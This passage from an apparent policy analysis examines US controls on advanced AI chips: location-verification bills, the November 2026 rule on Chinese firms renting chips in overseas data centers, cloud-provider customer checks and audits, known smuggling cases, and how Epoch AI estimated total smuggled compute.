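Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for each visit. The criticism is fair, given what allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. The committee's version also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, longer than the original bill allowed. If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement might not begin until December 2027.

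In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

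Nvidia later decided to require foreign cloud providers to use its software, which supports Foster's account, at least for newer chips. The association has a stronger case when it complains that the technology is untested, because neither Nvidia nor the government has published results that would refute this.

### The dispute over backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, the chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued the following month that building in kill switches would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit.

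Beijing continued its opposition in July 2026, when Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and the two other bills to the defense bill. It denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Supporters of location checks reasonably reply that the check itself doesn't have to read the customer's data or be able to shut the chip down. It uses an identity key that the chips already contain, and the server needs only a signature and the response time. Avellar and Grunewald propose a limited interface between the location function and the rest of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the check could reveal only a chip's general location.

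That reply doesn't fully answer a customer who distrusts the manufacturer. The customer can read the open-source software but would find it much harder to verify the firmware inside the chip, and a later update could add functions. Reber's argument also has some merit here, because any new code that handles the chip's keys could contain a flaw. Independent experts could examine the firmware, and Nvidia could separate the location function from anything that controls the chip's operation.

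Future rules may control chips as well as locate them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify that license before the chip could connect. A diverted chip might then be useless as well as detectable. But a chip that needs continuing American permission to work is very close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared, and lawful buyers in other countries might also object.

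## Renting controlled chips abroad through the cloud

When a company rents chips over a network, no chips go missing. The shipping papers can be accurate, an inspector can find every serial number in its rack, and the chips pass the location check. For example, a server in Johor that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 2 ms can't be in China, but every calculation it runs could be for a company in Beijing. To detect this kind of use, someone has to identify the customer, and the best evidence is in the cloud provider's own records.

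### Three ways to use chips without importing them

In a direct rental, a Chinese company signs a contract with a cloud provider in another country, and its engineers log in from China. The company can also rent through an intermediary that buys capacity from the provider and resells it, so the provider may know only the intermediary.

The largest customers can have a data center built abroad for them. The developer signs a long lease with one big tenant and borrows against the expected rent. Another company can own the servers inside.

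Before November 2026, all three arrangements were largely lawful as long as the Chinese company using the chips did not own them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers have needed a license since November 17, 2023, to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. A seller therefore generally needed a license to supply one H100 server to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent a hundred such servers in the same city without a license.

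Renting chips through the cloud was subject to some limits. Avellar and Grunewald note that Americans who help train AI models for companies based in countries under a US arms embargo may need a license if they know the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could also put conditions on cloud use in individual export licenses.

A January 2026 rule for chips sold to China itself requires the buyer to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

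### Reported arrangements in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia

The Wall Street Journal traced one arrangement from seller to end user in November 2025. Aivres, a California server builder partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million. The racks went into a data center in Jakarta, where the customer was INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so INF Tech had access to about 2,300. Each step appears to have been lawful at the time.

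In December 2025 the Financial Times reported a much larger arrangement in Japan. Tencent, one of China's biggest internet companies, was reportedly using most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips operated by the Japanese company Datasection, with another company acting as intermediary.

The Wall Street Journal described a Chinese company that rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia in early 2025. Its engineers flew there with suitcases full of hard drives containing the training data.

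The table compares these arrangements with the limit BIS later set. It counts each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s and assumes each of the 300 servers held eight H100s.

| Customer | Location | Chips | H100e | Multiple of the 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 | 5,300 | 7 |
| Tencent | Japan | Up to 15,000 | 34,500 | 45 |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia | About 2,400 | 2,400 | 3 |

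Other reports show that the practice was widespread but don't give chip counts. The South Korean news report *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites Reuters on DayOne, a Singaporean data center company that recently raised about $3.67 billion more for its sites in Johor. One customer, which Reuters presumed was ByteDance, supplied 69 percent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026.

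The DayOne figure is good evidence that one tenant can dominate a very large developer's business, but rent doesn't show how many chips are in the building or what kind. The list of known arrangements is probably far from complete. Renting was lawful, so prosecutors had little reason to investigate it, and neither party had to report it.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its new rule as a "logical extension" of the existing license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The rule doesn't regulate cloud services directly. It regulates the chips, and a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer them within a foreign country if all of these are true:

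- The items are advanced AI chips or computers containing them.
- They will be used in a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of capacity, directly or indirectly, to the customers described next.
- Those customers have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
- The company making the transaction has "knowledge" of this.

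BIS decides each application on its merits. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position that selling computing capacity is not an export. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Japanese cloud company bought 1,000 B200s for local customers, and a Chinese company now asks to rent 400 of them. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the request comes to:

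400 × 36,000 = 14,400,000 TPP

The cloud company would need a license before it agreed, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. If the Chinese company wanted only 300 chips, the total would be 10,800,000 and the cloud company would not need a license. Morrison Foerster adds that the duty falls on whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original export.

The limit applies to one data center or to a group of "linked" ones. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A provider therefore can't avoid the rule by putting half of a customer's chips in a second, linked building. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Wiley's summary refers to capacity for "an entity" and Morrison Foerster's to capacity for "companies". If ten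 unrelated Chinese companies each rented 500 H100s in one building, the provider would be under the limit on the first reading and far over it on the second.

Whether a company counts as Chinese depends on where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so its place of incorporation is fairly unimportant. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese even if Singaporeans run it, but a startup that Chinese engineers founded and headquartered in Singapore, with no Chinese parent, apparently does not. BIS expects data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, which takes more work than checking where it is incorporated.

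The "knowledge" standard is the same as for other exports. A server builder that sold to Datasection in Japan would need a license under this rule if the purchase contract named Tencent or if the builder ignored obvious signs of who would use the chips, but not if it had no idea. The word "indirectly" extends the rule to capacity that a Chinese company rents through an intermediary, but the provider still has to know or suspect that it is dealing with an intermediary.

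"Commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the exemption has reporting and due diligence conditions.

Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that wants to buy Rubin chips next year, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs, because the United States can't easily take them back.

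The rule apparently would not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, because a sale between two companies in the United States is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. However, BIS could get records from an American data center much more easily than from one in Johor.

### How small the limit is

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is tiny by the standards of modern data centers:

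- H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 760 chips, or 95 servers drawing 0.97 MW (1.5 MW with cooling)
- B200s: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 chips, or 42 servers drawing 0.6 MW (0.9 MW with cooling)

One Vera Rubin rack supplies roughly the same capacity and draws at most 240 kW.

Satellites become reasonably good at finding data centers at about 10 MW, at least ten times what these chips draw. Even the INF Tech racks, at 120 kW each, would need less than 6 MW with cooling. More fundamentally, the chips may be a small part of a data center whose location is already known. A customer at the limit would use about 1 percent of the electricity in a 100 MW data center, and nothing visible from outside would show which customer was using that share.

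A customer below the limit can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 760 H100s, the same work would take:

2,800,000 ÷ 760 ÷ 24 = about 154 days

BIS aims to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips to train advanced models. The limit is low enough to cover every arrangement in the table, and training a model at the current frontier would take far more than 760 H100s. However, the limit would not prevent a company from training a model like V3 if it were willing to take longer.

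### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider has much better information about its customers than any outsider does:

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and identity documents | The customer's headquarters and owners | An intermediary or front company may have signed |
| Payments | Who is funding the work | An affiliate in another country may pay |
| Chips reserved, with dates | Whether the customer is over the limit | Covers only one provider |
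| Network traffic | Where users log in from and how much data they move | Connections can pass through other countries |
| Power draw and chip activity | When the chips are busy, and in what pattern | Different kinds of work can look alike |

The reservation records are the most useful for the new rule because the limit depends on how many chips a customer can use, rather than what it does with them. The provider needs these records to bill customers, so they should be fairly accurate.

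Network traffic is weaker evidence. The training data for the 300 rented servers in Malaysia arrived in suitcases, so there would have been no large upload from China to notice. A login from a Chinese address is still a good reason to ask questions, but many non-Chinese companies have offices in China.

These records may also be divided between companies. A data center's landlord may have only the lease and the electricity readings, while the company that owns the servers has the customer list. An inspector who visited the landlord could therefore inventory the whole building without learning who was using the chips.

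### KYC by cloud providers

Checking large cloud customers should be manageable, because there can't be many of them. A provider with 20,000 H100s has room for at most 26 customers with 760 each. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, each of those customers would pay:

760 × $2 × 8,760 hours = $13.3 million a year

A provider can afford to find out who owns a customer that pays it $13 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking only customers that use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter, which would spare universities and small startups.

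They propose that these customers declare their line of business, what they will run and where. An independent auditor would then compare these declarations with company registers and annual reports. A small biology laboratory renting thousands of chips would stand out. But the comparison has the same weakness as it does for server sales, since a front company can easily describe itself as an AI business.

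A cloud provider has an advantage over a company selling servers because it has a continuing relationship with the customer. The server company checks the buyer once and then loses sight of the hardware, and nobody can cut off access to a server that has reached Shenzhen. The cloud provider can repeat the check at every renewal, notice when a new company begins paying the bills, and cut off access the same day if the customer's answers are false.

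The provider's incentives are a bigger problem than gaps in its information. If one tenant supplies 69 percent of a company's revenue, its managers have a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation of who that tenant is. BIS's knowledge standard makes deliberate ignorance risky only if someone eventually examines the provider's files.

Loan documents and share prospectuses could reveal Chinese customers that a provider would not voluntarily disclose to BIS. A lender financing a building for one tenant wants to know whether that tenant can legally stay. 황 cites a Reuters report that banks and investors are scrutinizing data center companies' dependence on single customers, their long-term contracts and their cash flow.

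### Audits of the capacity sold

Avellar and Grunewald also propose compute provisioning audits, in which an auditor or BIS checks how much computing each customer received. The provider would collect its allocation logs, bills and usage data, then calculate for each customer:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer actually achieved. For 1,000 H100s running 8-bit operations for 30 days at 40 percent utilization, the result is:

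1,979 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 = 2.05 × 10²⁴ operations

If the provider didn't measure utilization, it would have to assume a figure or estimate one from power use. If it assumed 40 percent when actual utilization was 20 percent, the result would be twice the true value. The provider would then add up each customer's jobs, check the total against the hours it billed, and report to BIS or an auditor twice a year.

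An auditor can check compliance with the November rule without the full calculation, because the rule limits the rate of computing and the formula gives a total. Those 1,000 H100s have a TPP of 15,800,000 whether they are busy or idle, so the auditor has to count only the chips that each Chinese customer can use at once. The full calculation would matter if BIS put a cap on total computing in a license.

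An auditor could also look for customers that the provider has left out of its report. The provider should account for every chip as rented out, used in-house, under repair or idle. If it listed 500 servers as idle while the electricity meter showed the building running near full load, the auditor should ask who was using them. This check requires an accurate inventory, so the serial number counts described earlier are still useful, even though they can't identify a customer.

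Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as medium in effectiveness and "relatively invasive", and list them as not yet in use for export controls. The effectiveness rating seems fair when an honest provider has a dishonest customer. But the audit depends heavily on KYC because the logs connect chips to an account, not to a parent company, so a front company's account would pass without anyone falsifying the numbers.

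Reporting twice a year is also slow. A customer could train a model like V3 in about five months using 760 H100s, or about two months using 2,000, and finish before the next report. Providers could report new contracts above the limit within a few days at little extra cost, since they would already have the contracts.

### Recognizing training from power and usage data

Training a large model usually produces a distinctive pattern of power use and network traffic. Thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so their power draw rises and falls in step, and traffic between servers is heavy for days or weeks. A service answering users' questions tends to be busier in the daytime, and its servers need not work in step. A cloud provider can measure power and internal traffic much more closely than an observer outside the building can.

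It is not known how well this works against real customers. No published test seems to measure how accurately a commercial provider can separate training from other work, including when the customer tries to disguise the training. Such a test would need to include reinforcement learning, a common training method in which a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, because much of that work is the same as answering questions.

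The main part of the BIS rule restricts capacity for both training and running advanced models, so a provider that finds a Chinese customer over the limit needs a license and doesn't have to determine how the customer uses the chips.

The recommender exemption is the exception, and it could be a large one because ByteDance and Alibaba both run enormous recommendation systems and also develop advanced language models. Older recommenders spend much of their time looking up stored information about users and products, which puts unusual demands on memory. Many newer ones are built on transformers, as language models are, so the two may be hard to distinguish by their power use and network traffic. The conditions on the exemption will probably rest mainly on the customer's statements and the provider's knowledge of its software. An auditor could test those statements by checking how the system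 connects to the customer's app, since a real recommender has to send its results to the app.

### Customers who split their orders

A company could stay below the limit of 760 H100s at each of several unconnected providers. If it rented 700 from each of five, it would have 3,500 in total, and each provider's records would correctly show it under the limit. The definition of linked data centers covers a provider's own network, but it is less clear whether it also covers five separate companies' sites when a customer coordinates work between them.

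Splitting rented chips across distant buildings makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips exchange data constantly and connections between the buildings are much slower than the cables between neighboring racks. Splitting hardly hinders a company that wants to answer customers' questions or run many separate experiments.

It also becomes cumbersome at large scale:

- 10,000 H100s: 10,000 ÷ 760 = at least 14 providers
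- 100,000 H100s: 100,000 ÷ 760 = at least 132 providers

A big company could probably manage 14 contracts, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep 132 secret or find that many suitable providers.

Affiliates create a similar problem inside a single data center. Two subsidiaries of the same Chinese group might each rent 500 H100s under different names. Under the ultimate parent test, the provider should add their rentals together, but it can do so only if it has traced both subsidiaries to the same owner.

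Avellar and Grunewald recommend that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. BIS could go further and add up the capacity that every provider reports for each ultimate parent. In the example of five providers, that would expose the 3,500 chips immediately if all five had identified the parent correctly and were willing to report. The total would omit capacity rented from providers in countries that don't cooperate.

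### Objections from industry and host countries

Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond if Washington acted alone.

Host countries are more immediately concerned about money. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (around $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of those projects depend on Chinese demand. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand at existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia.

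Early signs support Ong. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centers with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments. Falling prices also suggest that Chinese customers had been renting a good deal of this capacity, although new supply could also have lowered them.

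The rule doesn't ban Chinese customers. They can rent up to the limit without a license, apply for a license above it, and run recommenders under the exemption. Providers with American or local customers can replace some of the lost demand. How reassuring this is depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how quickly. President Trump's remarks on November 20 are unlikely to have reassured anyone. He told reporters that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes well beyond the rule, and acknowledged that he had not briefed his officials.

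Cloud companies object that they can't be sure who is behind every customer. That is a reasonable concern for a provider with thousands of small accounts, but only customers with hundreds of chips can reach the limit alone, which answers much of the objection. The companies have a stronger case on details such as how to add up linked sites, because a provider that can't tell whether two of its buildings are linked may turn away lawful customers or miss a violation. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider commenting on this and on the threshold before the comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

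There is also some doubt about who will work out those details. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. BIS's staff will have to interpret and enforce a rule they didn't write, on top of their existing work.

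Detection therefore depends heavily on the host governments. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of high-performance chips. A Malaysian regulator could demand contracts and usage logs from any provider in Johor, which BIS can't easily do from Washington. But the regulator might not share them with BIS, because a Malaysian data center could lose its largest tenant over any violation it reported.

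## How known cases came to light, and how much stays hidden

In most known cases, sellers' compliance staff or government investigators were the first to notice a problem. As far as public accounts show, nobody found any of the prosecuted schemes through satellite images or electricity records. Anyone estimating total smuggling has to start from these cases and guess how many others went unnoticed.

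### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table gives the earliest known sign that someone outside each scheme was aware of it. Where that sign is an arrest or a stopped shipment, investigators may have suspected the scheme for months beforehand.

| Case | Size (H100e) | First purchase or shipment | First known alarm or action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 2024 | Seller's compliance staff, by August 2025 | Up to 20 months |
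| Megaspeed | 0 to 111,000 | 2023 | Commerce Department monitoring, 2024 | Up to 2 years |
| Earthmade | About 8,500 | 2023 | Email to a Malaysian official, March 2024 | Up to 15 months |
| English's first Thai order | 4,800, none shipped | October 2023 | Seller's compliance review, January 2024 | 3 months |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | November 2024 | BIS agents stopped a shipment, February 2025 | 3 months |
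| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | August 2023 | Arrests, August 2025 | Up to 24 months |
| Janford Realtor | 126 | October 2024 | Law enforcement stopped two exports, by November 2025 | Up to 13 months |

Most of the sizes come from Epoch AI's list of cases. Hao Global's is the most reliable because it comes from a plea deal, while the others are still allegations. The ALX figure of about 1,600 H100s is eight times the 200 or so that the company reportedly bought from Super Micro. The higher figure would make sense if the company bought 200 eight-chip servers, and it would also fit better with exports worth tens of millions of dollars.

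An early warning did not always stop the chips from shipping. It ended the sale in the Thai case, but at Super Micro, senior colleagues allegedly worked to lift the holds compliance staff had placed on shipments.

Megaspeed is the only case here in which the government has described how its investigation began. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) credited "proactive monitoring" with revealing suspicious activity, without explaining what officials had been monitoring. The investigation then moved slowly:

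- 2024: The Commerce Department opens its investigation.
- Late 2024: US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).
- May 2025: Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
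- December 2026: Prosecutors bring the first US charges that describe smuggling on Megaspeed's behalf.

The statement partly defended the Commerce Department, which had been under heavy criticism for a week. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a much less flattering New York Times account, in which the investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened.

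The date of Nvidia's block is also in dispute. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) dates a halt in sales to October 2025, four months later than the joint statement. Megaspeed had been importing an average of 4,000 to 5,000 GPUs a month, so at that rate it would import up to 20,000 GPUs in four months. The two dates may refer to different steps, such as ending direct sales and then telling server builders to stop.

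Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and that Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). If that is right, officials suspected one of the largest buyers in Southeast Asia for at least five months before Nvidia stopped selling to it, and never sent Nvidia a letter, the simplest tool they had. Senator Tim Scott has ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

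Nvidia could have been more suspicious from the start. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that Megaspeed had raised no "red flags" in Nvidia's checks, although it had no revenue and unclear ownership, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). A new cloud company may well have no revenue, but unclear ownership is harder to excuse, especially in a company that went on to import $4.6 billion of hardware.

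### Whistleblowers

A large scheme needs many people to repack the servers, arrange the freight, write the invoices and open the bank accounts, and any of them could report it. In the Hao Global case, a tip led agents to the relabeled boards in New Jersey.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends paying for such tips. Its model is the program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty in a successful case. The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion by 2024, so the total penalties in those cases were:

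- If every award was 30 percent: $2.2 billion ÷ 0.3 = $7 billion
- If every award was 10 percent: $2.2 billion ÷ 0.1 = $22 billion

Under a similar whistleblower program for export controls, an award of 10 to 30 percent of the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials would have been $25 million to $76 million. In April 2025, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to create such a program. CNAS also recommends qui tam lawsuits, in which a private person sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty.

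The SEC figures probably overstate what rewards could do about chip smuggling. The SEC mostly deals with companies that have money in the United States and can pay. A front company in Kuala Lumpur may have no assets that an American court can reach, so a whistleblower's 30 percent share of the money collected could be worth nothing. Rewards should work best for employees of American server builders and distributors, who could report colleagues for ignoring warning signs. A warehouse worker in Malaysia might need a guaranteed minimum payment, and perhaps protection, to come forward.

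### Bank reports and seized messages

US banks must report transactions they find suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. Banks can see who is paying whom, which could have exposed the odd payments to ALX and Earthmade.

But banks file more than four million of these reports a year on every kind of crime, so FinCEN asks them to mark suspected export control evasion with a special term that helps investigators find the relevant ones. In 2023 FinCEN found that reports about evasion of the controls on Russia covered nearly $1 billion of transactions over roughly a year. That figure measures what banks found suspicious, so it doesn't show how much of the trade was illegal or how many shipments were stopped. It is also unclear how many reports have led to an AI chip case.

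Bank reports are also better suited to some schemes than others. Money arriving from China in a Florida realtor's account looks odd, but a Southeast Asian technology company paying an American server builder looks like ordinary business. Most of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have looked that way to a bank in the United States.

Investigators usually get messages later, once they have a suspect and can get a warrant for phones and email accounts, so messages rarely start a case. But investigators can use them to trace the history of a whole network from one suspicious shipment. Messages also help prove what people knew, which shipping records can't do. Examples include the message offering a customer 512 B200s and English's alleged complaint about strict suppliers.

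Defendants who cooperate can identify other suspects. Willy Sun's plea agreement requires him to help prosecutors, who announced charges against Shuwei Shao less than four weeks later. The timing is consistent with Sun having provided evidence against Shao, but prosecutors may already have had it.

By mid-November 2026, the Department of Justice had charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Six investigations are a small sample for judging the size of the trade, even when a few of them are enormous.

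### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch based it on two calculations, one starting with chips leaving lawful channels and the other with chips on sale in China.

The diversion calculation begins with a list of allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out attempts that it knows failed. It then reduces the total to allow for exaggerated or false claims, and increases it to allow for cases that nobody has found. Using the middle of each range it assumes, a rough version goes as follows:

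- All allegations: 282,000 H100e
- After counting half of Megaspeed's missing chips and three-quarters of the Super Micro servers: 191,000
- After assuming that 80 percent of the reporting is accurate: 191,000 × 0.8 = 153,000
- After assuming that 25 percent of diversion has come to light: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000

Epoch AI's own version is a simulation that draws each number at random thousands of times. Its median for this route is about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

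The resale calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, based on reporters' counts. It assumes that a dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, while end users arrange the rest themselves. With middle values, 2024 comes to:

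75 dealers × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000 chips

A few very large dealers would push the true average above 1,560, so the simulation gives a higher figure. Epoch AI also raises the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in that period, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million. The median estimate for the resale route over both years is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

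The least certain number here is sales per dealer, because the high end of the range is almost 60 times the low end. New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips in 2024, but spoke to only 11. Dealers also have reasons to exaggerate their stock to possible customers, or to understate it to journalists.

Every smuggled chip should appear in both calculations, once when it leaves lawful channels and once when it reaches a buyer. Epoch AI therefore averages the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, so the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the higher of the two medians.

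Averaging also makes the answer look more precise. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only five and a half times for the combination. That narrowing is justified if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated. Some are, since a wrong count of dealers doesn't affect the detection rate, but both calculations rely on some of the same news reports, so the combined interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

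### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two other estimates are often cited alongside Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the true figure could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. The table uses Epoch AI's versions of these figures, calculated for its own comparison, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

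| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, total | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are closely related, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. Zakaria projected 2025 from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its range for sales per dealer from CNAS and says the CNAS model "strongly inspired" its resale calculation. All three also depend on a few newspaper investigations. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates are probably too high as well.

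About half of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the mix of chips. Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher in chips but 47 percent higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. That assumption seems reasonable, since the Super Micro indictment describes B200s and the Financial Times found them widely available.

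CNAS gathered some evidence of its own by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave a quantity claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable", which is fair because several dealers may advertise the same supplier's servers and sellers don't have to prove that their stock exists.

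Still, it would be surprising if there were 132 listings and almost no chips. The listings are decent evidence of an open market, and they make two Biden administration officials' estimate of 25,000 restricted chips look very low. They are much less useful for choosing between estimates of 100,000 and 500,000.

### Where the 25 percent comes from

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate more than any other number. Epoch AI says its median detection rate of 25 percent was influenced by evidence from tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and from corporate fraud, where about 33 percent is detected.

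The table shows how much the estimated total depends on the detection rate. One column includes every alleged diversion, with no discount. The other applies Epoch AI's discounts and starts from 132,500 H100e, which is Epoch AI's median of 530,000 multiplied by a detection rate of 25 percent.

| Detection rate | Every allegation true | After Epoch AI's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.8 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |
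| 25 percent | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 60 percent | 470,000 | 220,000 |
| 80 percent | 350,000 | 170,000 |

The combined estimate would move less than this, because the resale calculation doesn't use the detection rate.

The table includes 60 percent because Epoch AI gives two different ranges. Its main text has a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The difference affects the low end but hardly changes the median or the high end. Readers can't tell from the published text which range the simulation used.

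A more basic problem with the comparison to tax and fraud is that nobody has measured how much AI chip diversion the authorities miss, so 25 percent is an educated guess. Researchers can measure detection of tax evasion and fraud because they have some way to find out what was missed. The US tax agency audits a random sample of returns. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, whose study of corporate fraud also arrived at one-third, looked at companies that came under unusual scrutiny after their auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002.

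The true rate is probably lower. Tax officials can compare nearly every taxpayer's return with reports from employers and banks, but BIS has no register of chips abroad, and much of the evidence is in countries where it can't demand records. Investigations also take years. Earthmade allegedly shipped its servers in 2023 and 2024, but the arrest came six months after Epoch AI published its list, so the list doesn't include the case.

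Other considerations point to a higher rate. Big orders come from a handful of suppliers and involve many people, and one seized phone can expose two years of shipments. What matters for the estimate is the share of chips detected, which can be much higher than the share of schemes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one scheme of 100,000 chips with a 60 percent chance of detection, and 500 schemes of 200 chips with a 2 percent chance each:

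- Share of schemes detected: (0.6 + 10) ÷ 501 = 2 percent
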